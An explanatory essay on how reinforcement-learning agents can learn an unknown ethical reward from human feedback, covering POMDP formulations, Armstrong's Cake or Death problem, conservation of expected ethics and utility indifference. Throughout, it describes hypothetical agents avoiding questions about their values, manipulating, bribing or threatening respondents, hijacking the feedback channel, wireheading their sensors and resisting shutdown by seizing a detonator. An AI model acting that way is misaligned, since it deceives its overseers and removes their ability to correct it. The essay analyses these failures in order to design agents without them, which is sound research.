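# Learning an unknown ethical reward from human feedback in reinforcement learning

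## What does it mean for an agent not to know which ethical reward is right?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The agent is a program or robot that makes a series of choices, and the score comes from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. Usually someone fixes that rule in advance, just as video game makers decide what earns points. Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically, and its researchers who use reinforcement learning mostly build the ethics into the reward function. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched the literature up to the start of 2024 and found that most papers changed either the reward function or the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions.

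A designer can also build an agent that starts without knowing the ethical reward, which is the reward function it ought to maximise. The agent assigns a probability to each of several candidate rewards and revises these probabilities as people answer its questions, show it what to do or correct it. So far this is a minority approach. Vishwanath and colleagues list only two papers under the mathematical framework that suits it best, the partially observable Markov decision process.

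### Choosing when the reward is known

A household robot has to clean the hallway outside a room where a small child is napping. The state is everything that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how dirty the floor is and whether the child is asleep. The actions are what the robot can do, such as vacuuming, sweeping or asking the owner a question. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, since vacuuming may or may not wake the child. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and a policy assigns an action to each state. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor, make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

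The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent gains slightly by reaching it sooner. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

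Two assumptions in this model matter for ethics. The first is that a reward function already exists. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the MDP defines optimal behaviour once it has a reward function, but doesn't specify where that function comes from. The second is that the agent always knows which state it is in. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) stresses that an MDP allows a great deal of uncertainty about the effects of actions but none about the current state.

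### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent doesn't fully know its state, as it would in an ordinary MDP. Part of the state is hidden, and the agent receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden part. Kaelbling and colleagues start with the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. The robot can't tell where it is from a single observation, so it keeps a belief, which here means a list of probabilities, one for each state it might be in. If the belief is computed correctly, no further detail of the robot's history would help it choose better. The policy then assigns actions to beliefs instead of states.

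Murphy describes decision problems in which a fixed, unseen parameter governs the rewards, and classes them as a special kind of partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) applies this idea to ethics by making the ethical reward itself part of the hidden state.

Suppose the robot in the hallway has two candidate rewards. Under one, the owner cares most about speed, and under the other, about letting the child sleep.

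| Action | Reward if speed matters most | Reward if sleep matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | 10 | −10 |
| Sweep | 4 | 8 |

The robot begins with a probability of 0.5 on each candidate. It asks which matters more, and the owner answers "sleep". People mishear questions and reply in haste, so suppose that owners give the true answer nine times in ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, takes each candidate's old probability, multiplies it by the probability of that answer under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

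P(sleep | answer "sleep") = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9

The result equals the reliability of the answer only because the robot started at 0.5. If it had started at 0.2 for sleep, the same answer would have raised that probability to about 0.69. With the start at 0.5, a second answer of "sleep" raises the probability from 0.9 to about 0.99 if its errors are independent of the first answer's, and a second answer of "speed" returns it to 0.5.

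The update matters because it can change what the robot does. Before asking, the expected reward is 6 for sweeping and 0 for vacuuming. The answer "sleep" changes these to 7.6 and −8, and the answer "speed" changes them to 4.4 and 8. Both answers are equally likely, so asking and then taking the better action has an expected reward of 7.8, compared with 6 without asking. The difference of 1.8 is the value of information, and the robot should ask if interrupting the owner reduces the reward by less than that. The value of information would be zero if sweeping were the better action after either answer.

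A POMDP treats a question like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both. In their best-known example, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger (a penalty of 100) and the other a prize (a reward of 10). Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. If the game has no fixed end and the agent initially considers both sides equally likely, the best plan is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other, which by Bayes' rule means a belief of about 97%. If listening is only 65% reliable, the agent needs a lead of five. An optimal agent therefore asks many questions before it acts when mistakes carry large penalties and answers are unreliable.

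### Reward, and evidence about reward

If the owner says "well done" after the robot sweeps, the effect of that remark depends on the robot's design. The word "reward" tends to obscure how designs differ in this.

In one common design, a person's praise is itself the reward. Each remark adds a point, and the agent tries to collect as many points as it can. Anything that produces praise then counts as success, including sweeping only when somebody is watching. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to reinforcement learning because he worried that a clever enough agent would tamper with its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues argue that this objection applies only to agents of this kind, which they describe as maximising "reward events".

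An agent can instead have the reward function from the start, as a formula it evaluates itself. Praise then no longer affects its score. Abel and colleagues argue that the agent also gains nothing from tampering, because it judges its long-term plans by the formula it has now, not by one it might have later. But the formula may be wrong, and an owner who shouts "stop, you'll wake her" gives such a robot no reason to reconsider its goal.

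When the ethical reward is unknown, the robot treats "well done" as evidence about which candidate reward is right. The praise is more likely under some candidates than others, and the robot updates its belief accordingly. The praise itself carries no reward, and praise that the robot got by tricking its owner should barely change the belief, provided the robot's model of how people give feedback allows for the trick. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also starts from the assumption that the objective represents a human evaluator's implicit values and that the agent has to infer it from that person's feedback.

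Experiments with human trainers suggest that the distinction has practical effects. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues that used feedback as the reward, with +0.5 for approval, −0.5 for disapproval and 0 for silence. It learned useful behaviour while the trainer was consistent but got worse when the trainer was inconsistent. In a later study, Cederborg and colleagues changed what trainers meant by silence by giving them different instructions, and the agent had to interpret silence differently to do well. A design that hard-codes silence as zero cannot do that. These results show that somebody has to decide what feedback means and that a wrong decision hurts performance, but they do not show that a Bayesian agent would have done better.

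### Uncertainty about outcomes, and about what is right

The robot in the hallway is unsure whether the vacuum cleaner will wake the child and how much that would matter. These two uncertainties need different treatment. An ordinary MDP already handles the first through its transition probabilities.

The −10 in the table is an average over uncertain outcomes. Suppose that when sleep matters most, a quick clean with the child still asleep is worth 10, waking her is worth −30, and the vacuum cleaner wakes her half the time. The average is then −10. If the robot learns that she sleeps through anything, vacuuming is worth 10 under both candidates, and it has no reason to ask about priorities. If it learns that she always wakes, vacuuming is worth −30 under one candidate and still 10 under the other. The robot then needs evidence about values to decide between the candidates, because learning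 more about the child's sleep won't help.

Abel and colleagues built both kinds of uncertainty into a toy problem named Burning Room. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route runs through any fire there is. The long route avoids it, but there is a 5% chance that the object burns in the meantime. Besides not knowing what will happen, the robot does not know whether the person would rather lose the object or the robot, which is a question about value. The answer can reverse the right choice even when the odds stay the same, since a can of soda is not worth a wrecked robot but a beloved pet may be.

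Both toy problems let one person's priorities determine what the agent ought to do. This is a simplification, because an owner who did not mind waking the child might be mistaken. Doubt about which ethical view is correct, as opposed to doubt about what a particular person wants, is called moral uncertainty, and asking the owner may not resolve it.

### Why leave the reward open?

The simplest reason an agent can't be sure which reward is right is that people who write rewards leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, and it does well. But her reward function has no sensible value for lava, so when the robot meets some, it drives straight in. They propose treating even a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its author wanted. A penalty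 for lava would have made no difference where Alice tested the robot, so leaving it out doesn't show that she is indifferent to lava. A robot that reasons this way remains unsure about lava and can go round it.

A hand-written reward for conversation would have to cover a list of requirements with no obvious end. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a helpful answer, which should be accurate, polite and safe, and also brief on some occasions and detailed on others. The usual remedy in language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and the developers fit a reward function to their choices. But the model then normally trains against that single learned function as if it were correct.

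In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a formal reason to distrust any single proxy for the true reward. In their model, the agent maximises a proxy without knowing the true reward. They prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy that scores only outcomes will tend to do worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance, unless the designer conveys an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The result covers proxies learned from human choices as well as hand-written ones.

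An agent with a belief over rewards is not necessarily safe, and the remedy Marklund and colleagues analyse is to limit the agent's capabilities. When no more evidence will arrive, an agent that maximises expected reward acts exactly as if the probability-weighted average of its candidate rewards were its known reward. In the hallway example, that average is 0 for vacuuming and 6 for sweeping, so a robot that can no longer ask will sweep. Most of the benefit of leaving the reward uncertain therefore depends on the agent continuing to receive and use feedback.

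### The contrast with rules

Researchers in the older tradition of machine ethics gave machines rules. A rule against vacuuming while the child sleeps works well until a jar breaks in the hallway and she is about to wake and walk out barefoot. Abel and colleagues contrast their proposal with four earlier systems and criticize each for what it could not learn.

In *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (2015), Briggs and Scheutz describe a robot architecture that checks an order against a list of conditions, such as whether the robot knows how to carry it out and whether doing so would violate a norm. Logical rules connect these conditions to a decision. For example, if the robot is obliged to do a task and has no permission to refrain, it adopts the task as a goal, and if it can prove that the task is unsafe, it refuses. But the robot cannot reason about conditions that nobody has encoded or learn new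 norms while it operates.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) used a deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission, that covers several agents at once. Here too the programmers had to supply every ethical rule beforehand, and the system could neither learn rules nor act when the right rules were uncertain. Its creators also acknowledged a difficulty when people fail to do what the robot has deduced they must do.

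MedEthEx, a program that advises on medical dilemmas, uses prima facie duties, meaning duties that a stronger duty can override. It learns from ethicists' verdicts which duty should prevail when they conflict. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tested the method in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* on a type of dilemma with three duties and 18 possible combinations. The program needed only four training cases to learn a principle that covered the rest, because people had already chosen the duties and put each dilemma into a standard form. MedEthEx could not discover a fourth duty, and it was not part of an agent that decides when to seek another verdict.

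Marcello Guarini's 2006 system differs from the others. It was a neural network that learned from examples labelled permissible or impermissible, without explicit rules, and could then classify new ones. But its classifications were hard to explain, and it was sensitive to the mix of training examples. If one actor appeared more often than another, the network could learn different standards for the two. It also did not choose its own questions or plan its own actions.

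Explicit rules still have an advantage, because a robot that follows one can give it as the reason for refusing. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied how robots should phrase such refusals, while Abel and colleagues list explaining a learner's behaviour as an open problem. Designers of a learning agent don't have to specify the right reward, but they do have to supply a set of candidates that contains it and a model of how people's feedback depends on which candidate is true. If a household robot's only candidates are speed and sleep, it will never learn that the owner was worried about the broken glass, however often it asks.

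## Why might an agent that learns its values avoid asking about them?

The hallway robot asked about its owner's priorities because its expected reward was 1.8 higher with a question than without one. That calculation assumed that the robot judged each later action by the belief it would hold at that time, and that the owner's priorities were the same whether or not the robot asked. If a designer drops either assumption, perhaps by accident, a robot with the same candidates and the same honest owner can get a higher expected reward by staying silent or by steering the owner towards a convenient answer. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, showed how this happens in Cake or Death, a toy problem he developed between 2012 and 2015.

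### Dewey's value learners

The design that Armstrong examined goes back to *Learning What to Value* (2011), in which Daniel Dewey objected to the goals that reinforcement learning can define. In the real world, an agent that learns from reward aims to maximise the reward it expects to receive, whatever its designers intended. People do not share that goal, so Dewey expected very capable agents of this kind to work against human goals. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that alters its own sensors so that they always report a win. Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, and it also worried Bostrom.

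A fixed utility function, which assigns a number to a state of the world or to a whole course of events, removes the incentive to avoid asking, but someone has to write it. Writing it is especially hard when the agent represents the world in a form its designers can't read, as neural networks do.

Dewey proposed an agent that holds probabilities over many utility functions, each a candidate reward. Its designers specify only what counts as evidence for each one. According to the forum discussion *value learners and wireheading*, such an agent chooses by considering every possible future history of its actions and observations. It scores each history using the probabilities over utility functions that it would hold if that history came about.

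### The formula, term by term

Dewey restated the idea for possible worlds on the institute's wiki, and Armstrong took up that version in a 2012 forum post, *Cake, or death!*. The agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) × [ Σ_u u(w) × P(C(u) | w) ]

Here w is a possible world, a full description of everything that happens, including what the agent does and what people tell it. P(w | e, a) is the probability that the agent is in world w, given the evidence e it has already seen and action a. Estimating this is an ordinary prediction problem, except that w includes the agent's own later actions, so the agent has to predict its own choices, as a chess player does when thinking several moves ahead.

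The part in square brackets is the score of a world. Each u is a utility function the agent considers possible, and u(w) is the number that u assigns to world w. C(u) is the statement "u is the correct utility", so P(C(u) | w) is the probability that u is correct if the agent is in world w. Suppose the agent trusts its programmers completely and u ranks cake above death. Then P(C(u) | w) is 1 in a world where they have said that cake is better and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. A less trusting agent would use probabilities in between, and it might remain uncertain even after collecting all the evidence.

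How the agent learns its values therefore depends entirely on P(C(u) | w), which the designer has to choose. Dewey listed the questions this leaves open, starting with whether "correct" means true or believed by humans. Armstrong took no side on whether moral truths exist. In his workshop paper *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), he defined a moral fact as any fact that designers have programmed the agent to treat as relevant to its morality.

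### Judging later choices by present values

The name Cake or Death comes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that awards a point per cake and one that awards a point per death. It can also ask its programmer which is right without losing any utility, and the answer will remove its uncertainty. Until the programmer answers, nothing in the agent's design makes baking the cake the better option.

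With the formula as written, the agent asks. If the answer is "cake", it bakes one cake and scores 1. If the answer is "death", it causes three deaths and scores 3. Both answers are equally likely, so asking has an expected score of 2. Without asking, its best option is to cause three deaths, which scores only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 because its values are split equally between cake and death.

An early formulation replaced P(C(u) | w) with P(C(u) | e, a), the probability that u is correct given the evidence so far and the action under consideration. Because the agent doesn't yet know which answer it will get, this probability is 0.5 whether the programmer goes on to say "cake" or "death". The agent can predict that it will bake a cake after hearing "cake", but it scores that cake at only 0.5. It scores the three deaths that would follow the other answer at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth the average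 of these, which is 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem. The agent grades its later actions by the values it holds now, although it will choose those actions by different values. Learning therefore looks to it like a way to end up acting on the wrong priorities. The hallway robot would fail in the same way if it graded its later actions by its present belief. It currently scores sweeping at 6 and vacuuming at 0, and it would sweep after the answer "sleep" and vacuum after "speed". Asking would then be worth 3 instead of 7.8, which is less than the 6 for sweeping, so the robot would sweep without asking.

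In other designs, it is desirable for an agent to judge the future by its current values. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent that does this, and that considers the effects of changing its utility function, will not change it. Abel and colleagues relied on this stability in an agent with a fixed reward formula, and a designer who is sure of the formula wants the agent to be stable in this way. But an agent that is supposed to learn its values has to judge its later actions by the values it will have then, as it does in the unaltered formula.

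### Foreseeing the answer without accepting it

Now suppose the agent uses the unaltered formula and has observed its programmer long enough to know that the answer would be "cake". Asking is then certain to lead to one cake, worth 1. In the world where it doesn't ask, nobody has told it the answer, so each utility function still has a probability of 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. The agent therefore causes three deaths, even though it knows what its programmer would have said. Armstrong compares this sophisticated version of the problem to plausible deniability.

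The agent's incentive to ask depends on which option is easier. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3 points and not asking would be worth 1.5, so the agent would give up as much as 1.5 points to hear an answer it already knew.

An agent that isn't sure of the answer may try to influence it. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask a leading or ambiguous question. He also points to the trolley problem, in which people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person and to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally alike. An agent that generalises its values from a few examples could therefore pick the cases that produce the verdicts it wants. It could even bribe or threaten the respondent, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

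Even an agent that uses Bayes' rule can avoid asking about its values. Armstrong's 2014 forum post, *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, gives the example of a child who wants a cookie. The child is confident that any parent would call stealing cookies wrong, so it takes one without asking. Suppose the child assigns 0 to leaving the cookie alone, 1 to taking it without a prohibition and −1 to taking it after one. Its choice is then rational, and the fault lies in its values, which make stealing wrong only if it asks. One commenter objected that real children are responding to penalties, which are lighter for those who never asked, and Armstrong accepted that the example was imperfect.

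### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy copies a rule about ordinary evidence. Let h be any hypothesis and suppose the agent is about to observe either o or its opposite, not-o. The probability it should expect to assign to h afterwards is

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h)

The average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals the present belief. The Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a wiki entry on the rule, points out that a small chance of strong evidence one way has to balance a large chance of weak evidence the other way. For example, the hallway robot that started at 0.2 for sleep had a 26% chance of hearing "sleep" and rising to about 0.69, and a 74% chance of hearing "speed" and falling to about 0.03. The weighted average is still 0.2. Armstrong also connects the rule with a principle that the philosopher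 Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, roughly that people who know what their future probabilities will be should adopt them now.

Armstrong's condition applies the same rule to values. For every utility function u and every action a,

E[ P(C(u)) | a ] = P(C(u))

where E is the expected value. No action, and no failure to act, may change the probability that the agent expects to assign to any utility function. He calls this conservation of expected ethics, and later researchers call a learning process with this property unriggable.

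The agent can still learn under this condition. If it has no idea what the programmer will say, asking moves the probability of cake from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, which average to 0.5. The condition rules out an agent that foresees the answer "cake" but still assigns cake a probability of 0.5, because asking would raise that probability to 1 with certainty. To satisfy the condition, an agent that foresees this answer must already assign probability 1 to cake. It then bakes a cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question.

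Conservation of expected ethics does not stop the agent in the naive version from avoiding the question. The naive version already meets this condition, because the programmer's answer is unpredictable and the expected probability stays at 0.5. The agent avoids asking because it judges later actions by its present values, and correcting this error requires changing the formula itself.

The rule holds automatically for facts that don't depend on what the agent does. Armstrong's example is the number of pulsars in the galaxy. Nobody can change their expectation of last year's number by deciding to do something now, but a sufficiently powerful being could change its expectation of next year's number by deciding to build or destroy some. Similarly, an agent whose values depend on whether it asks a question can change what it expects those values to be by choosing whether to ask.

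### When a sentence mixes facts and values

Armstrong then found a case that satisfies the condition and still goes wrong. The agent knows that it can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and it will learn which thing is easier to make before it has to choose. As things stand, it expects to make three of the easier thing, which is worth 1.5 under its evenly divided values.

Suppose a reliable source is about to tell an agent that the moral option is the hard one. After hearing this, the agent will make one of that option and score only 1, so it has a reason to avoid the conversation. It would have a strong reason to seek the conversation if the source were going to say that the easy option was the moral one.

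Cake and death are in exactly the same position here. The sentence doesn't favour either, so the probability of each stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does, and conservation of expected ethics holds. But the sentence does link values to facts. If cake turns out to be easy, an agent that has heard the sentence gives cake a probability of 0, while an agent that avoided it still gives cake 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition. For every u, every a and every fact h,

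E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

The agent's actions must not change the expected probability of each utility function, even when the agent assumes some further fact h. An agent that knows what the source would say must then already believe that if death is easy, death is not the moral option, so avoiding the conversation no longer lets it keep the higher score. When h is trivially true, this conditional requirement reduces to the original one, so it also covers the agent that foresees a simple answer of "cake".

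An agent that uses the unaltered formula and meets the conditional requirement never has a reason to avoid learning about facts, values or a mixture of the two when that learning carries no penalty. It also has no special incentive to learn about values. It asks when the answer could improve a decision, and if it could not affect the world at all, it would be indifferent to changes in its values.

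*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends I. J. Good's 1967 proof that free information cannot lower expected utility from learning about the world to thinking harder about one's values. Good's result holds when the agent's acts do not affect the facts in question. In London and Mohseni's model, an agent splits a rough option into more precise versions and discovers how much it values each, so it can choose the best version instead of accepting the average. They prove that such reflection has strictly positive expected value if the agent is uncertain how it will turn out and if its present valuation of each option equals the valuation it expects to have afterwards.

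The agent that foresees "cake" breaks that second requirement, because it values three deaths at 1.5 and knows that it would value them at 0 after asking. An agent that can't predict the answer meets the requirement, because its later value would be either 3 or 0, with an average of 1.5. London and Mohseni treat the requirement as part of being rational. That is reasonable for a person reflecting on commitments they already have, but the designer of a machine has to find a way to build it in.

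### Conservation as a limit on actions

Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that met his conditional requirement. He suggested starting from initial probabilities and adjusting them until the equalities held, but doubted that this was possible in general. He also thought the requirement might be too strong to be useful unless designers restricted the facts it covered.

Everitt and Hutter found a partial solution. Their agent learns its utility function from a reward signal and takes a single action. It keeps two sets of probabilities for the reward it will see, one from its model of the world, including its sensors, and the other from its beliefs about which utility function is correct. The agent may only take actions for which the two sets agree. Suppose a chess program has no idea which positions count as wins, and the possible rewards are 1, 0 and −1. Its beliefs about utility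 give a reward of 1 a probability of one third. If it considers jamming its sensor so that the sensor always reports 1, its model of the world gives that reward a probability of 1. The two probabilities differ, so the program may not jam the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter prove that every permitted action satisfies a version of conservation of expected ethics. In their analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. Jamming the sensor is like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

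Everitt and Hutter also prove that without the restriction, their value learner values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does. This counts against Dewey's proposal, because an agent can hold probabilities over utility functions and still have the same incentive to wirehead. Their remedy requires the designer to supply two sets of probabilities that agree whenever nothing has interfered with the sensors, and they leave open how to do that reliably.

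### Paying the agent to accept new values

Armstrong settled for making an agent indifferent to changes in its values, a weaker goal than guaranteeing that it would adopt its future values as soon as it could foresee them. The idea came from his *Utility indifference* (2010), which uses the example of a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against humanity. A capable AI would try to seize the detonator or control the person, unless its designers could make it indifferent to the explosion.

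The 2014 post *Proper value learning through indifference* uses a charity example to explain how indifference extends to values. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks a pound to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. Somebody who wants the donor to switch to Oxfam can offer to give £9 to the malaria charity if they do. The donor counts their £10 to Oxfam as worth £1 to the malaria charity, so the total is unchanged and they have no reason to accept or refuse.

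A designer can pay an agent directly in utility. Suppose the agent currently maximises u and a signal will switch it to v. Write u→v for the event that the signal gets through, and u→u for the event that it fails. The designer arranges for the signal to have a minute chance of failing permanently, so that the agent can meaningfully calculate what would have happened without the change. At the switch, the agent's overall utility becomes

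U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

plus constants from earlier changes. The agent loses the score it expects under its new values and gains the score it would have expected under its old ones.

Suppose u counts deaths and v counts cakes, and the agent can either cause three deaths or bake one cake. After the switch from u to v, U = v − 1 + 3, so baking the cake gives 3, the same score the agent would have got without the switch. The agent also can't gain by preparing for the switch. If it first set up the kitchen to produce ten cakes, the amount subtracted would rise to 10 and the total would still be 3.

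Under Armstrong's theorem, the agent maximises only u before its utility function changes to v and only v afterwards, and it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The theorem requires that the utility functions be bounded, or at least that the agent be unable to produce unlimited utility. In an update to the 2014 post, Armstrong wrote that Paul Christiano had convinced him this method also solves the problem of sentences that mix facts and values.

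The drawback is that the agent plans as if its values will never change, which leads to some strange behaviour. Suppose it can gain 5 points of u today or 6 next week, and its values will switch tomorrow. It waits, because it would collect the 6 points if the signal to switch failed. Next week it no longer cares about u and collects nothing. It will also sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. A household robot that cares only about speed today would throw away its quiet broom to save a second, even if it knew that tomorrow it would care about the child's sleep. Armstrong acknowledges, citing work with Nate Soares and others, that the agent may also have no reason to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and could build other agents without it.

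Above all, an indifferent agent has no incentive to learn what it ought to value. A commenter on the 2014 post argued that the method shouldn't count as value learning, since the agent passively accepts the values people impose on it. Armstrong replied that the agent would still resist changes made outside the channels its designers had approved. He also thought indifference was safer than a built-in desire for moral improvement, because nobody knows how an agent would pursue it. Designers could add a measured preference for learning afterwards, but this would make the agent less indifferent. His later post *Learning values versus indifference* (2017) describes the tradeoff. An agent that is uncertain about its values has an incentive to learn them and protect the learning process, but also to manipulate them. An indifferent agent has none of these incentives.

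### Is the problem only a bad definition of "world"?

Some readers doubted that any of this was necessary, including one commenter on the 2012 post who couldn't see how the agent could foresee "cake" and remain undecided. In standard decision theory, a possible world specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow, including those it doesn't choose. There are then only two worlds, one where the programmer would say "cake" if asked and one where the programmer would say "death". An agent that knows it is in the first gives cake a probability of 1 without asking. Three deaths are worth 0 to it and one cake is worth 1, so it bakes the cake whether or not it asks. This definition excludes Armstrong's third world, where nobody has asked and the correct utility is therefore unsettled. The commenter conceded that "world" could also naturally mean everything that actually happens,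 as it did for Armstrong.

Another commenter on the 2014 post argued more broadly that designers should have the agent treat its beliefs about what is really valuable like any other beliefs, and maximise expected utility given its uncertainty about both values and the world. The agent could then not change the right answer by avoiding a question, just as it could not change the weather by not reading the forecast. Armstrong replied with the example of a rule under which something is bad if and only if a human says it is bad. An agent with that rule could stop anything from becoming bad by killing every human. Designers want a rule about what people would say if they spoke freely and without manipulation, but somebody then has to define "freely" and "manipulation".

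The commenter replied that even a rudimentary model would treat people's statements as caused by their wishes. If the agent pressured someone, the pressure would explain what that person said, and the statement would no longer be evidence of their wishes. A third participant thought that recognising pressure on a human mind would take far more than a rudimentary model. The reply was that designers need not define pressure in general if they can describe one setting free of it.

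The commenters are right that if the correct utility is a fact that the agent's choices can't affect, conservation of expected ethics follows from probability theory. Armstrong had said much the same about a morality that was "real and objective". His difficulty was specifying such a fact for a machine. In an early system, the easiest thing for programmers to specify is an input field that they control, but the agent may be able to alter the field or influence the people who fill it in. Pointing the agent to human values themselves doesn't fully solve this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that an agent could correctly locate value in a human and still be motivated to make that human's values easier to satisfy, for instance with a drug. In 2016, Abel and colleagues had nevertheless used the commenters' approach in their POMDP.

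## Does treating the ethical reward as a hidden state fix this?

Armstrong set out the conditions that a value-learning agent should meet, but he didn't know how to build one that met them. Abel and colleagues proposed a way at a 2016 workshop. Their agent solves an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes which candidate ethical reward is right. It handles uncertainty about the reward with the same calculations a robot could use to handle uncertainty about which corridor it is in.

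### One objective and changing beliefs

The hidden state has two parts. One part, x, covers ordinary facts, such as whether a room is on fire. The other, θ, identifies the ethical reward. The designer writes a single reward function R(x, θ, a), where a is the agent's action. It awards points for cakes if θ is "cake" and for deaths if θ is "death". This function never changes. As evidence arrives, the agent updates only its belief b about x and θ.

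The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

Σ_s b(s) × V^π(s)

where s is a complete hidden state, including θ, and V^π(s) is the expected return from following π when s is the true state. The agent works out V^π(s) using the reward that is correct in s, together with the answers that people would give in s. It then averages over the states it considers possible.

Abel and colleagues point to two differences between the POMDP and Armstrong's formula. Armstrong's agent maximises a mixture of utility functions whose weights can depend on its actions. In the POMDP the objective stays fixed, so the agent can't make the objective easier to achieve by avoiding information. Armstrong's formula also lets a designer specify the agent's predictions about people's answers separately from its beliefs about the correct utility. In the POMDP the correct utility is a hidden fact that influences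 the answers, so any prediction about an answer is also a prediction about the utility.

The designer still has to supply the candidate rewards and the observation model, which gives the probability of each answer under each candidate. Abel and colleagues expected existing research to provide some of this. They mention inverse reinforcement learning (which infers a reward from demonstrations), the SABL algorithm (which learns from human feedback signals), and work on translating natural language into reward functions.

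### Cake or Death as a POMDP

This version of Armstrong's problem has three states: cake is right, death is right, and the problem has ended. The agent can bake a cake, kill three people or ask. Baking and killing end the problem, while asking leaves the state unchanged and produces a truthful answer, "cake" or "death". The agent scores 1 for baking if cake is right, 3 for killing if death is right, and 0 otherwise. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that cake is right and 0.5 that death is right.

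| Policy | Value if cake is right | Value if death is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent therefore asks. This calculation ignores discounting, although an agent that asks has to wait a step before it receives any reward. With a discount factor γ, asking is worth 2γ, which is more than 1.5 only if γ is above 0.75. If γ were lower, the agent would kill three people without asking.

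Killing when cake is right scores zero, with no penalty for the wrongful deaths, so an agent that couldn't ask would kill unless it gave cake a probability of at least 0.75. The POMDP makes the agent handle questions sensibly, but it doesn't correct the reward function's absurd treatment of killing. If each wrongful death lost the agent 1 point, killing at once would have an expected score of 0, and an agent that couldn't ask would bake. Asking would then add 1.5 to the expected score instead of 0.5, because the agent's best option without an answer would be worth less.

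### Why Armstrong's three failures disappear

The naive agent avoided asking because it scored later actions by its current values. In effect, it gave a probability of 0.25 to each combination of an answer and a correct utility, including the one where the programmer says "cake" and death is right. The two mismatched combinations added nothing to its score, so asking was worth only 0.25 × (1 + 3) = 1. In the POMDP, the programmer says "cake" only when cake is right. The two matching combinations therefore have a probability of 0.5 each, and asking is worth 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2.

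The agent in the sophisticated version knew that the programmer would say "cake" but still gave a probability of 0.5 to cake being right. A POMDP agent can't hold both beliefs if answers are always truthful, because the probability of hearing "cake" then equals the probability that cake is right. An agent certain that it would hear "cake" is therefore certain that cake is right, so it scores killing at 0 and bakes without needing to ask. *Value learning ultra-sophisticated cake or death* had already required this of a good design.

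If the programmer gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the probability of hearing "cake" is 0.1 + 0.8 × b(cake), which is never more than 0.9. The agent therefore can't be certain which answer it will hear, unless it has separate evidence about when the programmer makes mistakes.

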